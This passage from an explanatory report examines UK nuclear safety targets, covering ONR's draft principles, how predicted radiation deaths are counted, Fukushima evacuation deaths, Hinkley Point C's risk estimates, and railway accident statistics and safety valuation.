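ONR changed some of the other lower figures, all for radiation doses. For a member of the public outside the site, the annual dose in normal operation rises from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts, a risk of about 5 in a million by ONR's earlier conversion. For people outside the site in accidents that the plant is designed to withstand, the figure rises from 0.01 to 0.1 millisieverts. ONR gives practical reasons for the first change, including the doses likely around existing and modern plants and how accurately anyone can measure them. It has therefore relaxed its scrutiny of small, routine risks, as the government wanted, without changing the figures for disasters.

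One consultation question was whether the principles are consistent with the approaches of other British safety regulators. ONR did not mention the tenfold gap between its target and HSE's reference point.

### Practical elimination

ONR's draft also includes a key principle that operators should show they have "practically eliminated" accidents that could lead to a large or early release of radioactivity. A release is large if it would require measures to protect the public, such as evacuation, that were not limited in time or area. It is early if it would happen before those measures could take effect.

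An operator can show practical elimination by proving that the accident is physically impossible, or by showing with a high degree of confidence that the design makes it extremely unlikely. A low calculated frequency is not enough to show the latter. The operator also needs suitable safety measures at each of the first four levels of "defence in depth", a series of barriers that should work as independently as possible. These levels are preventing faults, detecting and controlling them, protecting the plant if they develop, and limiting the damage in a severe accident. The fifth level, the off-site emergency response, does not count towards the demonstration. ONR accepts that demonstrating practical elimination may be disproportionate for some facilities.

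Like the older Principle 44, this principle is about the release rather than the number of people it kills. It also depends on the emergency measures that a release would require, as did one of the options the inspectors rejected in 2006. They doubted then that they could base a number on such measures, but the new principle avoids this difficulty because it sets no numerical target.

The lack of a number leaves the new principle's relation to Risk Indicator 9 unclear. A large reactor release that would kill several hundred people and was expected once in 200,000 years would be within the BSL, but an inspector might well decide that it was not "extremely unlikely". The new principle would then be the stricter test. It could also cover accidents that Risk Indicator 9 does not, such as a release that made a thinly populated area uninhabitable but killed fewer than a hundred people. Small doses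 spread over a very large population might eventually cause a hundred deaths without requiring any lasting evacuation, and only Risk Indicator 9 would then apply.

### Critics, delays and what is still to come

Stirling and Johnstone, researchers at the University of Sussex, argued against the reforms in October 2026. According to nuclear-news' *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), they argue that the government's drive to deregulate is based on assumptions instead of evidence. They accuse the government of playing down safety risks, denying that any trade-offs exist, and never comparing nuclear power with cheaper and faster alternatives. They also suggest that military pressure is a less visible motive, because the civil industry helps sustain the skills and suppliers Britain needs for its nuclear submarines.

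Their point about trade-offs is the most relevant to Target 9. Fingleton may be right that many rules achieve nothing, and those could be abolished without loss. But relaxing a rule that slightly reduces a small risk means accepting a little more risk in return for cheaper or faster construction. That may be worthwhile, particularly if the alternative is burning more gas, but it is still a trade-off. The argument about submarines concerns the government's motives, and even if it were true, it would not show that any particular risk figure was wrong.

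ONR has not changed the figures for large accidents, so critics have little to object to in them so far. They have more reason to watch how inspectors act when risks are below the lower figure and how the law defines gross disproportion, because a weaker ALARP duty could make sites less safe even if Target 9 stays the same. According to DESNZ (2026), the government's energy department, campaign groups asked at a meeting in May 2026 which nuclear nation's safety standards Britain would not follow. The department replied that Britain would continue to align with International Atomic Energy Agency standards. ONR describes practical elimination as consistent with international guidance, so that part of the draft will probably survive.

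Supporters of reform have complained that it is too slow. The panel was due to report by June 2026, but at the end of July ONR was still waiting for its findings. In September, Wangmo reported that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, had found significant headway on only 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations. That month, according to World Nuclear News, ONR told the chancellor that it had issued new guidance to help operators write clearer and more proportionate safety cases.

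By early December 2026, neither the panel's report nor the final edition of ONR's principles, due by the end of the month, appeared to be public. ONR intends to update its risk framework once it has the panel's findings, and is open to revising the principles again after 2026 if some changes take longer, so the figures for hundred-death accidents could change even after the final edition. The lower figure seems more likely to change than the upper one, because the government specifically wants clearer expectations for risks below the broadly acceptable boundary, whereas the upper figure came through HSE's tolerability framework, which the panel may not revise.

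## What counts as a death under the nuclear target

Whether a site meets ONR's figures for hundred-death accidents depends partly on which deaths its operator counts. Target 9 includes immediate and eventual deaths, on or off the site. A few of the dead might be workers or neighbours who fell ill within days. The rest would be statistical deaths. An analyst might predict a hundred extra cancer deaths over several decades, but nobody could identify the people who died because of the accident. Cancer kills well over 150,000 people in the UK every year, so the extra deaths would not show up in cancer statistics.

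### Early deaths, late deaths and the no-threshold assumption

Above a threshold, a dose of radiation received over a short time damages the bone marrow and other tissues, and a large enough dose can kill within weeks. According to *Radiological Analysis for Fault Conditions* (2024), a guide for ONR inspectors, acute effects begin at about 0.1 gray to the whole body, and a dose of more than several gray is usually fatal. (The gray measures how much energy the body absorbs.) Doctors could identify each victim of these early deaths and the cause, as they could after a chlorine leak.

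Smaller doses of radiation raise a person's chance of dying of cancer years later. To estimate these late deaths, analysts measure doses in sieverts, which adjust the absorbed energy for the long-term harm it does. They make the "linear no-threshold" assumption that the risk is proportional to the dose, however small the dose is.

The evidence comes largely from highly exposed people, such as survivors of the atomic bombs and miners who breathed a lot of radon. Most people affected by a reactor accident would receive far lower doses, and analysts estimate their risk by extending the straight line down towards zero. The true risk at such doses could be higher or lower than this estimate, or there might be none. In two illustrative cases, ONR puts the uncertainty in the risk factor at a factor of three either way for radioactive iodine from a reactor and a factor of two either way for plutonium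 from a fire. If an analyst predicted 100 deaths from iodine, the actual number could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about 33 to 300, even if the analyst knew exactly how much would escape.

### From doses to deaths

ONR's guide gives the risk of death as 5.5% per sievert, a figure from ICRP's *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (2007). ICRP is an independent charity, and nearly every country bases its radiation rules on its advice. The 5.5% measures "detriment", which also gives some weight to cancers that patients survive, so using it as a risk of death probably overstates the number of deaths slightly.

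If the risk is proportional to the dose, the expected number of deaths depends only on the collective dose, which is the sum of everyone's doses in person-sieverts. Multiplying the collective dose by 0.055 gives the expected number of deaths, so a hundred deaths require 100 ÷ 0.055, or about 1,800 person-sieverts. Very different accidents could produce this total.

| People exposed | Dose to each | Each person's added risk of death | Predicted deaths |
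|---|---|---|---|
| 18,000 | 100 millisieverts | 1 in 180 | 100 |
| 1.8 million | 1 millisievert | 1 in 18,000 | 100 |
| 68 million (roughly the UK) | 0.027 millisieverts | 1 in 680,000 | 100 |

The dose in the last row is about 1% of the average yearly dose in Britain. By the same arithmetic, that average dose causes about 9,700 deaths.

A dose can therefore be negligible for each person and still matter under Target 9. If an accident gave everyone in the UK 0.1 millisieverts, the new lower figure for a neighbour's yearly dose in ONR's draft, the operator would have to count about 370 deaths. The two rules are consistent because the yearly figure protects individuals, while Target 9 concerns a total, which depends heavily on the size of the population.

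### Where the counting stops

Radioactivity can cross borders and remain in the soil for centuries, so an operator has to decide where and when to stop adding up doses. ONR's 2014 principles limit the calculation to the UK population and to 100 years, following studies by the Health Protection Agency. The table shows how much such limits can change the result for a hypothetical release with a collective dose of 4,000 person-sieverts. Each row removes one more part of the dose.

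| What the operator counts | Person-sieverts | Predicted deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Every dose, everywhere, for all time | 4,000 | 220 |
| Only doses in the UK | 3,000 | 165 |
| Only doses in the first 100 years | 2,600 | 143 |
| Only doses above some minimum | 2,000 | 110 |
| Only doses that remain after a ban on contaminated food | 1,500 | 83 |

The same release causes 220 deaths on the first line and does not count towards Target 9 on the last. Either the minimum dose or the food ban alone would leave more than a hundred deaths, but together they bring the total below the threshold.

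Counting only deaths in the UK is hard to defend morally, since a cancer in Dublin or Rotterdam is as bad as one in Leeds. The prevailing westerly wind would often carry much of a release from an east coast station over the North Sea towards other countries. A British regulator may reasonably set limits on behalf of the British public, but the target then covers only part of the harm.

Even within the UK, many of the deaths would occur far from the site. According to ONR's guide, the most widely used model of how a plume spreads is reliable only from 100 metres to several tens of kilometres, partly because it assumes the weather is the same along the plume's whole path as at the site. Inspectors have to find out where and when the operator predicts deaths, and whether its software can model those distances.

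The importance of the 100-year limit depends on the substance. Caesium-137, one of the main contaminants after a reactor accident, loses half its radioactivity every 30 years, so about nine-tenths of it has decayed after a century. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years and hardly decays in that time. The limit therefore excludes little of the potential dose from caesium but could exclude much more of the dose from plutonium, if people still lived on the contaminated land.

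Food may be the largest source of long-term exposure. ONR puts the uncertainty in models of how radioactivity passes into food at a factor of 2 to 20. Diets also differ between countries, so fresh milk may be an important source of radiation in Britain but an insignificant one in Japan or France. The software used for a foreign reactor design may assume that country's eating habits.

For Target 9, operators may take credit for food bans, evacuation and other protective measures, provided they can justify them. They should allow for the chance that a measure fails. If the release in the table is expected once in 50,000 years and the food ban works nine times out of ten, the release causes more than a hundred deaths only when the ban fails, or once in 500,000 years. ONR also warns that operators should not treat protective measures as a way to get doses below a target. This is hard to distinguish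 from taking credit for them, because a realistic estimate of what the authorities would do can also bring doses below a target.

The risk framework in ONR's 2026 draft, which contains Risk Indicator 9, does not include the UK limit or the 100-year limit. Neither do the draft's chapters on fault analysis and radiological protection. The ONR consultation paper does not mention dropping these limits. Read literally, Risk Indicator 9 would include deaths abroad and in the distant future, which would make it stricter even though its two frequencies are unchanged.

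ONR probably didn't intend this. It has shortened the principles throughout by moving detail into supporting guides, and the limits may reappear there. But the current guide refers readers back to the principles for both limits, describes advice on them as "evolving", and is not due for a major review until April 2027. If ONR publishes the draft unchanged, inspectors could spend some months with no clear rule on which deaths count.

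### The dispute over trivial doses

The minimum dose is the most contentious limit in the table. In its 2007 recommendations, ICRP said that adding up very low doses over long periods was inappropriate, and that nobody should calculate cancer deaths from trivial doses to many individuals. ONR repeats this warning almost word for word in the annex to its 2014 principles. Yet in the main text ONR expects the hundred deaths under Target 9 to come mainly from "very low doses to very large populations".

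These statements are compatible only if some very low doses are not trivial, and ONR gives no figure below which a dose is trivial. That figure could determine whether any deaths are counted. If an accident gave everyone in the UK 0.027 millisieverts, a minimum of 0.02 would keep all hundred deaths in the count, while a minimum of 0.03 would remove them all.

ICRP has good reason to be cautious. Nobody has observed the risk from 0.027 millisieverts, so multiplying a guess at that risk by 68 million people only makes the guess look precise. If doses below some threshold cause no cancer, the true number of deaths could be zero. Such figures can also frighten people out of proportion to the danger, or lead a company to spend money reducing tiny doses to millions of people instead of protecting a few workers from large ones.

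On the other hand, under the no-threshold assumption, spreading the same collective dose over more people does not reduce the expected number of deaths. A risk of 1 in 680,000 is nothing to worry about for one person, but if 68 million people run it, about a hundred of them die. Counting only doses above a minimum would also give designers a perverse incentive. A taller chimney might dilute a release until each person's dose fell below the minimum, and the predicted deaths would not be counted even though the collective dose was much the same.

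The count is also useful even if it predicts deaths poorly. ONR's guide describes Target 9 as, in effect, a way to judge how well a design limits the chance of a large release. Here, a hundred predicted deaths can represent a certain amount of contamination. ICRP (2021) itself calls collective dose a valuable tool for "optimisation", or choosing between ways of protecting people. If a designer compares two filters, an error in the risk per sievert affects the predicted deaths for both and does not change which filter is better.

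A fixed threshold of a hundred deaths lacks this advantage, because an error in the risk per sievert can move a site across it. It seems reasonable to keep counting small doses, as long as ONR and operators treat the result as a measure of the size of a release and do not tell the public that a hundred people would die. ONR should still define "trivial", since two operators with identical plants could otherwise reach opposite results.

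### The weather and the hundred-death threshold

Even with agreed rules for counting deaths, the toll from a release depends heavily on the weather. Analysts therefore repeat the calculation for many samples of real weather, which gives a range of death tolls with a probability for each. Some releases would kill more than a hundred people in some weather and fewer in the rest, so the operator has to decide how much of their frequency counts towards the target.

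ONR's guide gives two methods. In the first, the operator counts the whole frequency of the release if at least half of the range is above a hundred deaths, and none of it otherwise. In the second, the operator counts only the part of the range above a hundred.

The choice of method can determine whether a site exceeds the BSL. In the earlier example of two releases, each expected once in 40,000 years, the second method put the site over the BSL because the wind blew inland a quarter of the time. Under the 50% rule, neither release counts, so the site's total is zero. If the wind blew inland 60% of the time, both releases would count in full, giving a total of once in 20,000 years, five times the BSL. The second method would give a total of once in 33,000 years.

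The second method is closer to the wording of Target 9, which concerns how often a hundred or more people die. But ONR warns that it is unreliable if most of the releases kill fewer than a hundred. ONR gives the example of two accidents whose most likely death tolls are 60 and 70. Neither would count under the 50% rule. If the operator counts only the part of each range above a hundred, however, the accident most likely to kill 70 contributes more than ten times as much as the other, although it is only slightly worse.

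This happens because only the extreme end of each range reaches a hundred deaths, and probabilities there fall very quickly as the number of deaths rises. If both ranges were bell curves with a standard deviation of 12 deaths, a hundred deaths would be 3.3 standard deviations above the first peak and 2.5 above the second. About 1 in 2,300 releases of the first kind would then kill more than a hundred people, compared with 1 in 160 of the second. An analyst who slightly changed an assumption about rainfall could change the site's total tenfold.

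ONR's other pair of accidents has middle values of 600 and 700 deaths. Both ranges are almost entirely above a hundred, so both methods count nearly the full frequency of each accident, and the two contribute about equally. The difficulty therefore arises only at sites whose total comes mainly from releases near or below the threshold. If a site also has more frequent accidents that kill many hundreds, these make up most of the total and the tails hardly affect it.

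ONR tells inspectors to apply the threshold of 100 deaths flexibly, and not to overlook an accident just because it would kill 99 people. It also suggests looking at the peak and total numbers of deaths, which would reveal a misleading tail. ONR considers an accident killing 1,000 people less acceptable than an equally frequent one killing 100, although Target 9 treats them the same. An F-N curve for the whole site would show all this at once.

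### Deaths from evacuation

Target 9 covers only deaths from exposure to radiation. After the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear station in Japan, which followed an earthquake and tsunami, many people died for other reasons. Frail patients died from being moved, and the health of elderly people declined in temporary housing, where they were cut off from their doctors, neighbours and work.

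Japan keeps an official count of "disaster-related deaths", which are deaths from worsening injuries or from illness caused by the strain of living as an evacuee. The Reconstruction Agency's *東日本大震災における震災関連死の死者数* (2026) lists 3,810 up to the end of 2025. Fukushima Prefecture had 2,350, of whom 2,112 were over 65. The earthquake and tsunami directly killed 15,901 people across Japan, and 2,519 are still missing, according to Adnkronos' *26,000 People Still Evacuated 15 Years after Tohoku Triple Disaster* (2026).

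The nuclear accident did not cause all of the 2,350 deaths, because the earthquake and tsunami also drove people in Fukushima from their homes. The dates of the deaths give some evidence of the accident's share. In Fukushima, where radiation kept many people away from home for years, 40% of the disaster-related deaths came more than a year after the earthquake, compared with 4% in Iwate and Miyagi, the other two prefectures that the tsunami hit hardest.

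The locations of the deaths support the same conclusion. The Daily Yomiuri's *573 deaths ‘related to nuclear crisis’* (2012) reported that 13 municipalities in or near the evacuation zones had certified 573 deaths by February 2012. By the end of 2025, the total for the same 13 was 2,276, or 97% of the prefecture's count. Two of them, Iwaki and Minamisoma, are coastal cities that the tsunami also struck, so the total includes some deaths that would have happened without the nuclear accident.

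The count consists of deaths that local authorities attribute to the disaster when families apply for condolence money, which is 5 million yen if the dead person was the main earner and half that otherwise. Adnkronos' *15 Years On, Japan Still Struggles with Disaster-Related Deaths* (2026) reports that Japan has no uniform national criteria for these decisions, and that applicants need so much paperwork that some may give up. The figure could therefore be too high in some towns and too low in others.

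A rough calculation still shows how dangerous evacuation can be. About 160,000 people had left their homes by May 2012, some of them voluntarily, according to Fukushima Prefecture's *Transition of the number of evacuees* (2026). If the nuclear evacuation caused only half of the 2,276 deaths, it killed about 0.7% of the people who left. At 5.5% per sievert, a radiation dose of about 130 millisieverts would carry the same risk. ONR expects the authorities to consider evacuating people next to a site at doses between 10 and 100 millisieverts. Evacuation at the bottom of that range could kill more people than it saved, although a short, orderly evacuation that did not follow a tsunami would presumably be much safer.

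As a result, an operator can claim credit for an evacuation because it reduces people's doses, but does not have to count anyone the evacuation kills. A release that would kill 150 people through radiation if everyone stayed might kill 50 through radiation and 500 through evacuation if they left. Evacuating would bring the release below the threshold, even though the total number of deaths would more than triple.

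An operator that relies on an evacuation to meet the target has already made assumptions about what the authorities would do, so it would be more consistent to require it to estimate the deaths the evacuation would cause as well. One argument for leaving these deaths out is that they depend on local authorities' decisions and the quality of care homes as well as on the plant. Nobody has a factor like 5.5% per sievert for predicting them either, and the operator's ALARP case has to include an accident's direct effects on society anyway.

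### Whether an early and a late death should count alike

Target 9 gives the same weight to a worker who dies within a month and a pensioner who dies of cancer forty years later. One objection is that the worker loses more life. Someone killed at 40 loses roughly 40 years, whereas someone exposed to radiation at 40 in the same accident who dies of cancer at 70 loses about 15. Health researchers often measure harm in years of life lost. *Changes in long-term life expectancy and years of life lost* (2025), for example, does this using records of 276,314 deaths in Fukushima Prefecture from 2006 to 2018. Measured in years of life lost, a hundred such cancer deaths would equal about 38 early deaths.

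The threshold can then leave out the worse of two accidents. A release that killed 90 people within weeks, and nobody later, would not strictly count towards Target 9, but one that caused a hundred fatal cancers over the following century would. If each early death meant 40 lost years of life and each late death 15, the total loss would be 3,600 years for the first accident and 1,500 for the second.

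Other harms matter besides the years of life lost. People generally dread cancer, and a long illness is a harm in itself. After a large release, millions of people might worry for decades that they would be among the hundred to die, and anyone who developed cancer might blame the accident, usually wrongly. However, a hundred sudden deaths in one town would overwhelm its hospitals and leave hundreds of relatives bereaved on the same day, which a hundred late deaths among 68 million people would not.

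How much late deaths should count depends on the purpose of the limit. They should count for very little if regulators want to prevent the shock of many people dying together, but if the aim is to limit the total loss of life, they should be included, perhaps with less weight to allow for the years already lived. Including late deaths also suits ONR's use of the count as a surrogate for the whole disaster, since their number roughly follows the size of the release. Operators already have to calculate early and late deaths by different methods, so they could report the two numbers separately with little extra work, and inspectors could then see which kind of accident they were judging.

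## Hinkley Point C: estimating the frequency of a hundred-death accident

EDF, the French utility now building Hinkley Point C, and AREVA, a French reactor manufacturer, published a Target 9 calculation for their UK EPR, the large pressurised water reactor design used at the station. Outsiders can follow almost all of the calculation. The companies submitted it to ONR for generic design assessment, in which regulators examine a design before anyone chooses a site.

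EDF and AREVA's pre-construction safety report, *PCSR* (2012), estimates that one reactor would have an accident capable of killing a hundred or more people once every 12.5 million years. This frequency is 125 times lower than the BSL but only a fifth lower than the BSO, which EDF and AREVA had adopted as their design objective.

### From a fault to a damaged core

The analysts first estimated how often the reactor's core would be badly damaged. One path to such damage begins with a small leak in the cooling circuit. Pumps should then inject water, but a shared fault could disable all of them. The operators would have 30 minutes to start cooling the reactor rapidly by another route, and the analysts estimated a 4.3% chance that they would fail.

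More than 11,000 combinations of failures like this make up 95% of the total, which EDF and AREVA put at 7.1 in 10 million a year, or once in 1.4 million years. No one kind of accident dominates. Breakdowns in the chain of cooling systems account for 17%, leaks for 15% and loss of grid power for 15%. Debris such as seaweed blocking the cooling water accounts for most of a further 11%. For such outside hazards, EDF's *Sub-chapter 15.2* assumes a generic British site on a coast or estuary.

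### From a damaged core to a release

Next, the analysts worked out what would happen to the containment, the strong building around the reactor. They sorted the outcomes into about 25 release categories, which fall into three groups.

| State of the containment | Frequency for one reactor | Share of core damage | Counted towards Target 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds, and ventilation systems work | once in 2.1 million years | 68% | No |
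| Holds, but ventilation systems fail | once in 6.7 million years | 21% | No |
| Fails, or radioactivity bypasses it | once in 13 million years | 11% | Yes |

The frequency of the last group therefore makes up most of the final figure. Accidents in the spent fuel pool, and a few in which radioactivity escapes without core damage, add about 5%.

### From a release to a hundred deaths

EDF and AREVA estimated the size of release that would kill a hundred people from earlier studies: a 1993 guidebook for Britain's gas-cooled reactors, a 1982 study of accidents at Sizewell B, and European utilities' criteria for new reactors. They had no particular site to model, so they did not do a full analysis, which would simulate each release in many samples of weather, calculate doses across the population, and convert them into deaths. Their estimate therefore relies on the older studies' models of weather,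 population and dose.

From the 1993 guidebook they took the results for the British site where a given release would kill the most people. They did not name it, and they acknowledged that the site data were out of date. They also allowed for the EPR's core, which contains more radioactive material than those of existing British reactors. They then counted any release that exceeded one of three limits:

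- 0.1% of the core's iodine
- 0.01% of its caesium
- 0.001% of its ruthenium, together with 0.0001% of either of two other groups of elements, the lanthanides and cerium

This is close to the method of the old Principle 44, which the nuclear inspectors had replaced in 2006 with a count of deaths. The calculation included doses only for the separate targets on individuals. Those targets apply to a hypothetical child who stays 500 metres downwind for a week, and every release that counted towards Target 9 would give that child more than 1,000 millisieverts.

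EDF and AREVA also took a shortcut by treating each release category as entirely above or entirely below the threshold. They set the limits low enough to include some releases that would kill only a few tens of people on average. Two of the categories they counted were borderline, but these contribute less than 2% of the total. Counting a category's whole frequency is also cautious, because the wind would sometimes carry the release out to sea.

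The shortcut can also underestimate the frequency, because it leaves some categories out entirely. A release that kills 40 people on average might kill more than a hundred in bad weather, but none of its frequency is counted. The categories left out include accidents in which the containment holds but the ventilation fails, which are nearly twice as frequent as all the counted accidents together. If one in seven of them killed a hundred people, the reactor would exceed the BSO. This may be unlikely, since EDF and AREVA reported that these releases were well below the limits, but nobody can check it without a range of death tolls.

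### The releases that dominate

The table groups the counted accidents by how the radioactivity escapes. A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year.

| Route | Accidents per billion reactor-years | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Containment fails late in the accident | 34 | 43% |
| Containment fails early | 17 | 22% |
| Core damage with a leak that bypasses the containment | 13 | 16% |
| Containment does not seal properly | 8 | 10% |
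| Spent fuel pool overheats or drains | 3 | 3% |
| Other | 5 | 6% |

A single category, late failure without the containment's water sprays, accounts for 41% of the total. A late failure gives the authorities more time to move people.

EDF and AREVA also multiplied the frequency of each release by the amount of caesium-137 in it. This changes the ranking completely, with the spent fuel pool accounting for about 86% of the risk. The average pool accident must therefore release nearly 200 times as much caesium as the average of the other accidents counted. If deaths are roughly proportional to the caesium released, pool accidents probably account for most of the expected deaths from large releases at an EPR, although they hardly affect the Target 9 figure. An F-N curve would show them as a long tail at the right-hand end.

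### Two reactors and a real site

The published figure is for one reactor, but Hinkley Point C will have two, and Target 9 applies to the whole site. If accidents at the two reactors were independent, the site's frequency would be 1.6 in 10 million a year, or about once in 6 million years. That is above the BSO but only about a sixtieth of the BSL. Hinkley may be a better site than the one EDF and AREVA assumed, which would lower the figure.

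The reactors are not fully independent, because a storm that cut the grid connection or a mass of seaweed in the cooling water could affect both. In the extreme case where they always failed together, the frequency would stay at once in 12.5 million years, but each accident would release twice as much radioactive material. *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026), an overview of practice in more than twenty regulators and technical bodies, still lists adding up risk across several reactors as an emerging problem. South Korea avoids this problem by applying its limits on the risk of death to each reactor separately.

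ONR accepted the generic analysis. Its *Step 4 Probabilistic Safety Analysis Assessment* (2011), which examined an earlier version, concluded that the results met the BSO for Target 9. ONR's inspector had checked samples of the work, as is normal. The companies had submitted the work before the Fukushima accident, and ONR required them to show separately how they would apply its lessons.

EDF and AREVA described their societal-risk figure as only approximate and promised a more detailed analysis of the real site during licensing. According to ONR's *Probabilistic Safety Analysis (PSA) workstream assessment to inform nuclear site licensing* (2013), the inspector recommended a licence before this analysis was done, mainly because the operating company had shown that it could produce a suitable analysis later. The company planned to adapt the generic model to Hinkley, starting with the risks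 from grid failures, loss of cooling water, snow and wind.

The company's 2012 safety report for Hinkley covered both reactors, but ONR's *Assessment Report for Work Stream B5* (2014) notes that it reused generic material from March 2011 that was already out of date. A major revision was due before construction of the main nuclear buildings. The generic figure still seems to be the only one in general circulation for both Hinkley Point C and Sizewell C, the Suffolk station that will use the same design.

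### Uncertainty in the consequences

ONR's guide for inspectors lists the uncertainties in every step from an accident to a person's risk of death, including those already given for food and for the risk of death from a dose. Its two examples are iodine-131 from a large leak in a pressurised water reactor and plutonium-239 from a fire at a reprocessing plant. These are the main steps, and the true value at each one could be higher or lower by the factor given.

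| Step | Iodine from a reactor | Plutonium from a fire |
|---|---|---|
| Radioactive material present at the start | under 1.2 | under 1.2 |
| Amount that escapes | 5 to 50 | 10 to 1,000 |
| Spread through the air | 10 | 20 |
| Transfer into food | 2 to 20 | 2 to 20 |
| Dose from breathing it in | under 1.2 | 5 |
| Dose from swallowing it | under 1.1 | 10 |
| Risk of death for a given dose | 3 | 2 |

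Engineers know very well what is in a reactor core, because they have the fuel's history and well-tested computer codes, but they know much less about what would escape in an accident. The release depends on how badly the fuel is damaged, how iodine reacts with water and steam, where the containment leaks, and what the operators do. There have been few serious accidents to learn from, and those happened at different kinds of plant. ONR tells inspectors not to place too much confidence in detailed models of these processes.

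For iodine, the uncertainty factors for the amount released, its spread and the risk of death multiply to between 150 and 1,500. Independent errors partly cancel, so the combined factor is between about 20 and 100. Even with a factor of 20, a release predicted to kill 100 people could kill anywhere from 5 to 2,000. This range is probably too wide for a national death toll, because the factor for spread applies to the air at one place, and a plume that misses one town may reach another.

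EDF and AREVA's result is less sensitive to these errors than a predicted death toll would be, because they used consequences only to decide which accidents to count. Even if every accident with core damage killed a hundred people, the frequency would be about 7 in 10 million a year, which is seven times the BSO but about a fourteenth of the BSL. The comparison with the BSL therefore depends mainly on the estimated frequency of core damage. The comparison with the BSO is much less robust, because also counting only the accidents in which the containment holds but the ventilation fails would raise the frequency to 2.3 times the BSO.

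### Uncertainty in the frequencies

The frequency of core damage is uncertain too. EDF and AREVA ran 30,000 simulations, varying the failure rates of equipment and the other inputs. In 90% of them, the frequency of core damage was between 3.1 and 12.4 in 10 million a year. If it were at the top of that range and the same share of accidents led to a large release, the frequency of hundred-death accidents would be 1.4 in 10 million a year, above the BSO.

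Simulations like these cover only the uncertainties that analysts put into the model. ONR warns that they generally understate the total uncertainty because they omit what nobody knows about how an accident would develop. EDF and AREVA also had to assume that the operating instructions and training would be complete and well written, although the British versions did not yet exist.

They also left earthquakes out of the total. A separate study examined how much shaking the plant could withstand, and they expected that including earthquakes would not push the frequency of core damage above their target of once in 100,000 years. But the margin below the BSO is only 2 in 100 million a year, so earthquakes would use it up if they caused a large release once in 50 million years.

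Reactors have not operated for long enough to test the estimate. The world's nuclear power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Even if there had been no large release in that time, the record would show with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 1 in 6,700 a year, a limit nearly 2,000 times EDF and AREVA's figure. There were large releases at Chernobyl and Fukushima, although those reactors were of older designs. ONR concludes more generally that safety cases should not rely too heavily on absolute estimates of risk that lack empirical evidence.

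### What the figure is good for

The estimate is more useful for comparing designs. EDF and AREVA calculated that an EPR would release more than 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137 (a terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays a second) once in 13 million years. Several countries use this threshold to define a large release. Finland's limit for new plants is once in 2 million years, according to Gordon and colleagues, so the EPR would meet it by a factor of about six. The caesium figure is almost the same as the Target 9 result, which suggests that ONR learned little about this design from Target 9 that it would not have learned from a limit on caesium.

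Designers can also use the calculation to see where to look for improvements. Control systems contribute the most to core damage, at 23%, and the seals on the main coolant pumps are the most important individual components. ONR found good evidence that the designers had used the analysis this way.

In one case, however, EDF and AREVA revised the model instead of the plant. Preliminary results in 2008 suggested that they might be able to reduce the risk from the containment failing to seal. They later reported that improvements to the model had greatly reduced the estimated risk, and they did no further work on changing the design or procedures to reduce it. The first model may have been too pessimistic, but an inspector would still need to check whether the new estimate reflected better evidence about the valves or only more favourable assumptions.

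## Railways: whether a death in a large accident should count for more

Britain's railways have had enough fatal accidents for analysts to draw an F-N curve from experience, whereas nobody can check a reactor's estimated risk by counting hundred-death accidents. The rail industry also put a price on multiple-fatality aversion. In the 1990s British Rail was willing to spend 2.8 times as much to prevent a death in a large accident as to prevent one on a station platform. The industry dropped the higher value in 2003, after researchers asked members of the public whether they wanted it.

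### How many deaths come from large accidents

*Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways* (Evans, 2020) lists 81 fatal collisions, derailments and overruns from 1967 to 2019, which killed 321 people. Counting these accidents by number of deaths gives an F-N curve.

| Deaths (N or more) | Accidents | Observed frequency | Share of all deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | once in 8 months | 100% |
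| 2 | 44 | once in 14 months | 88% |
| 5 | 18 | once in 3 years | 68% |
| 10 | 5 | once in 11 years | 43% |
| 30 | 3 | once in 18 years | 36% |
| 50 | 0 | none in 53 years | 0% |

Nearly half the accidents killed one person, while five large accidents caused 138 of the deaths, or 43%. That share is sensitive to single events. Without the worst accident, which killed 49 people at Hither Green in 1967, it would be 33%.

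Fatal accidents have also become much less frequent. The number per train-kilometre fell by about 7.4% a year, although the average number of deaths in each accident showed no clear trend. Evans estimated that by 2019 the expected frequency of fatal accidents of this kind was about one in six years. If 5 in 81 still killed ten or more people, one that large would happen about once in 90 years. Two fatal train accidents have happened since. Three people died at Carmont in Aberdeenshire in 2020, according to RAIB, the government's rail accident investigators, and one died at Talerddig in Wales in 2024, according to RSSB's *Annual Health and Safety Report 2024/25*.

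Large accidents account for a smaller share of deaths when more kinds of accident are counted. Evans lists collisions between trains and road vehicles separately, and only two of those 196 accidents killed ten or more people. With both lists combined, large accidents caused 27% of the deaths. Most people who die on the railway are not in a train crash. Evans (2013) shows in *The economics of railway safety* that collisions and derailments away from level crossings caused 8% of accidental deaths on British railways in 2000–2009, excluding trespassers. With trespassers and suicides included, the share was below 1%. A railway trying only to save as many lives as possible would spend much of its effort on level crossings, platforms and keeping people off the tracks.

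### The value of preventing a fatality

To compare a safety measure's cost with its benefit, the railway needs a sum of money for each death it expects to prevent, called the value of preventing a fatality. *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013) explains this value using a group of 100,000 people who would each pay £20 on average to reduce their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay £2 million for a reduction that would prevent one death on average, so the value is £2 million. The figure represents what people will pay for small reductions in risk, not the price of a particular person's life.

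Until 1988, the Department of Transport valued the prevention of a road death mainly by the output the victim would have produced. It then switched to what people were willing to pay for greater safety and set the value at £500,000. It has since raised the figure each year in line with inflation and national income per head. The rail industry adopted the willingness-to-pay approach in the early 1990s and had to decide whether to use the road figure too.

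### British Rail's two values

In December 1988 a collision at Clapham Junction in south London killed 35 people. Sir Anthony Hidden's inquiry recommended that British Rail install automatic train protection (ATP) on much of its network within five years. ATP monitors a train continuously and brakes it if it is going too fast for the track or the signals. ATP would have prevented 32 of the 81 accidents on Evans's list, but not the Clapham accident, which was caused by faulty signal wiring.

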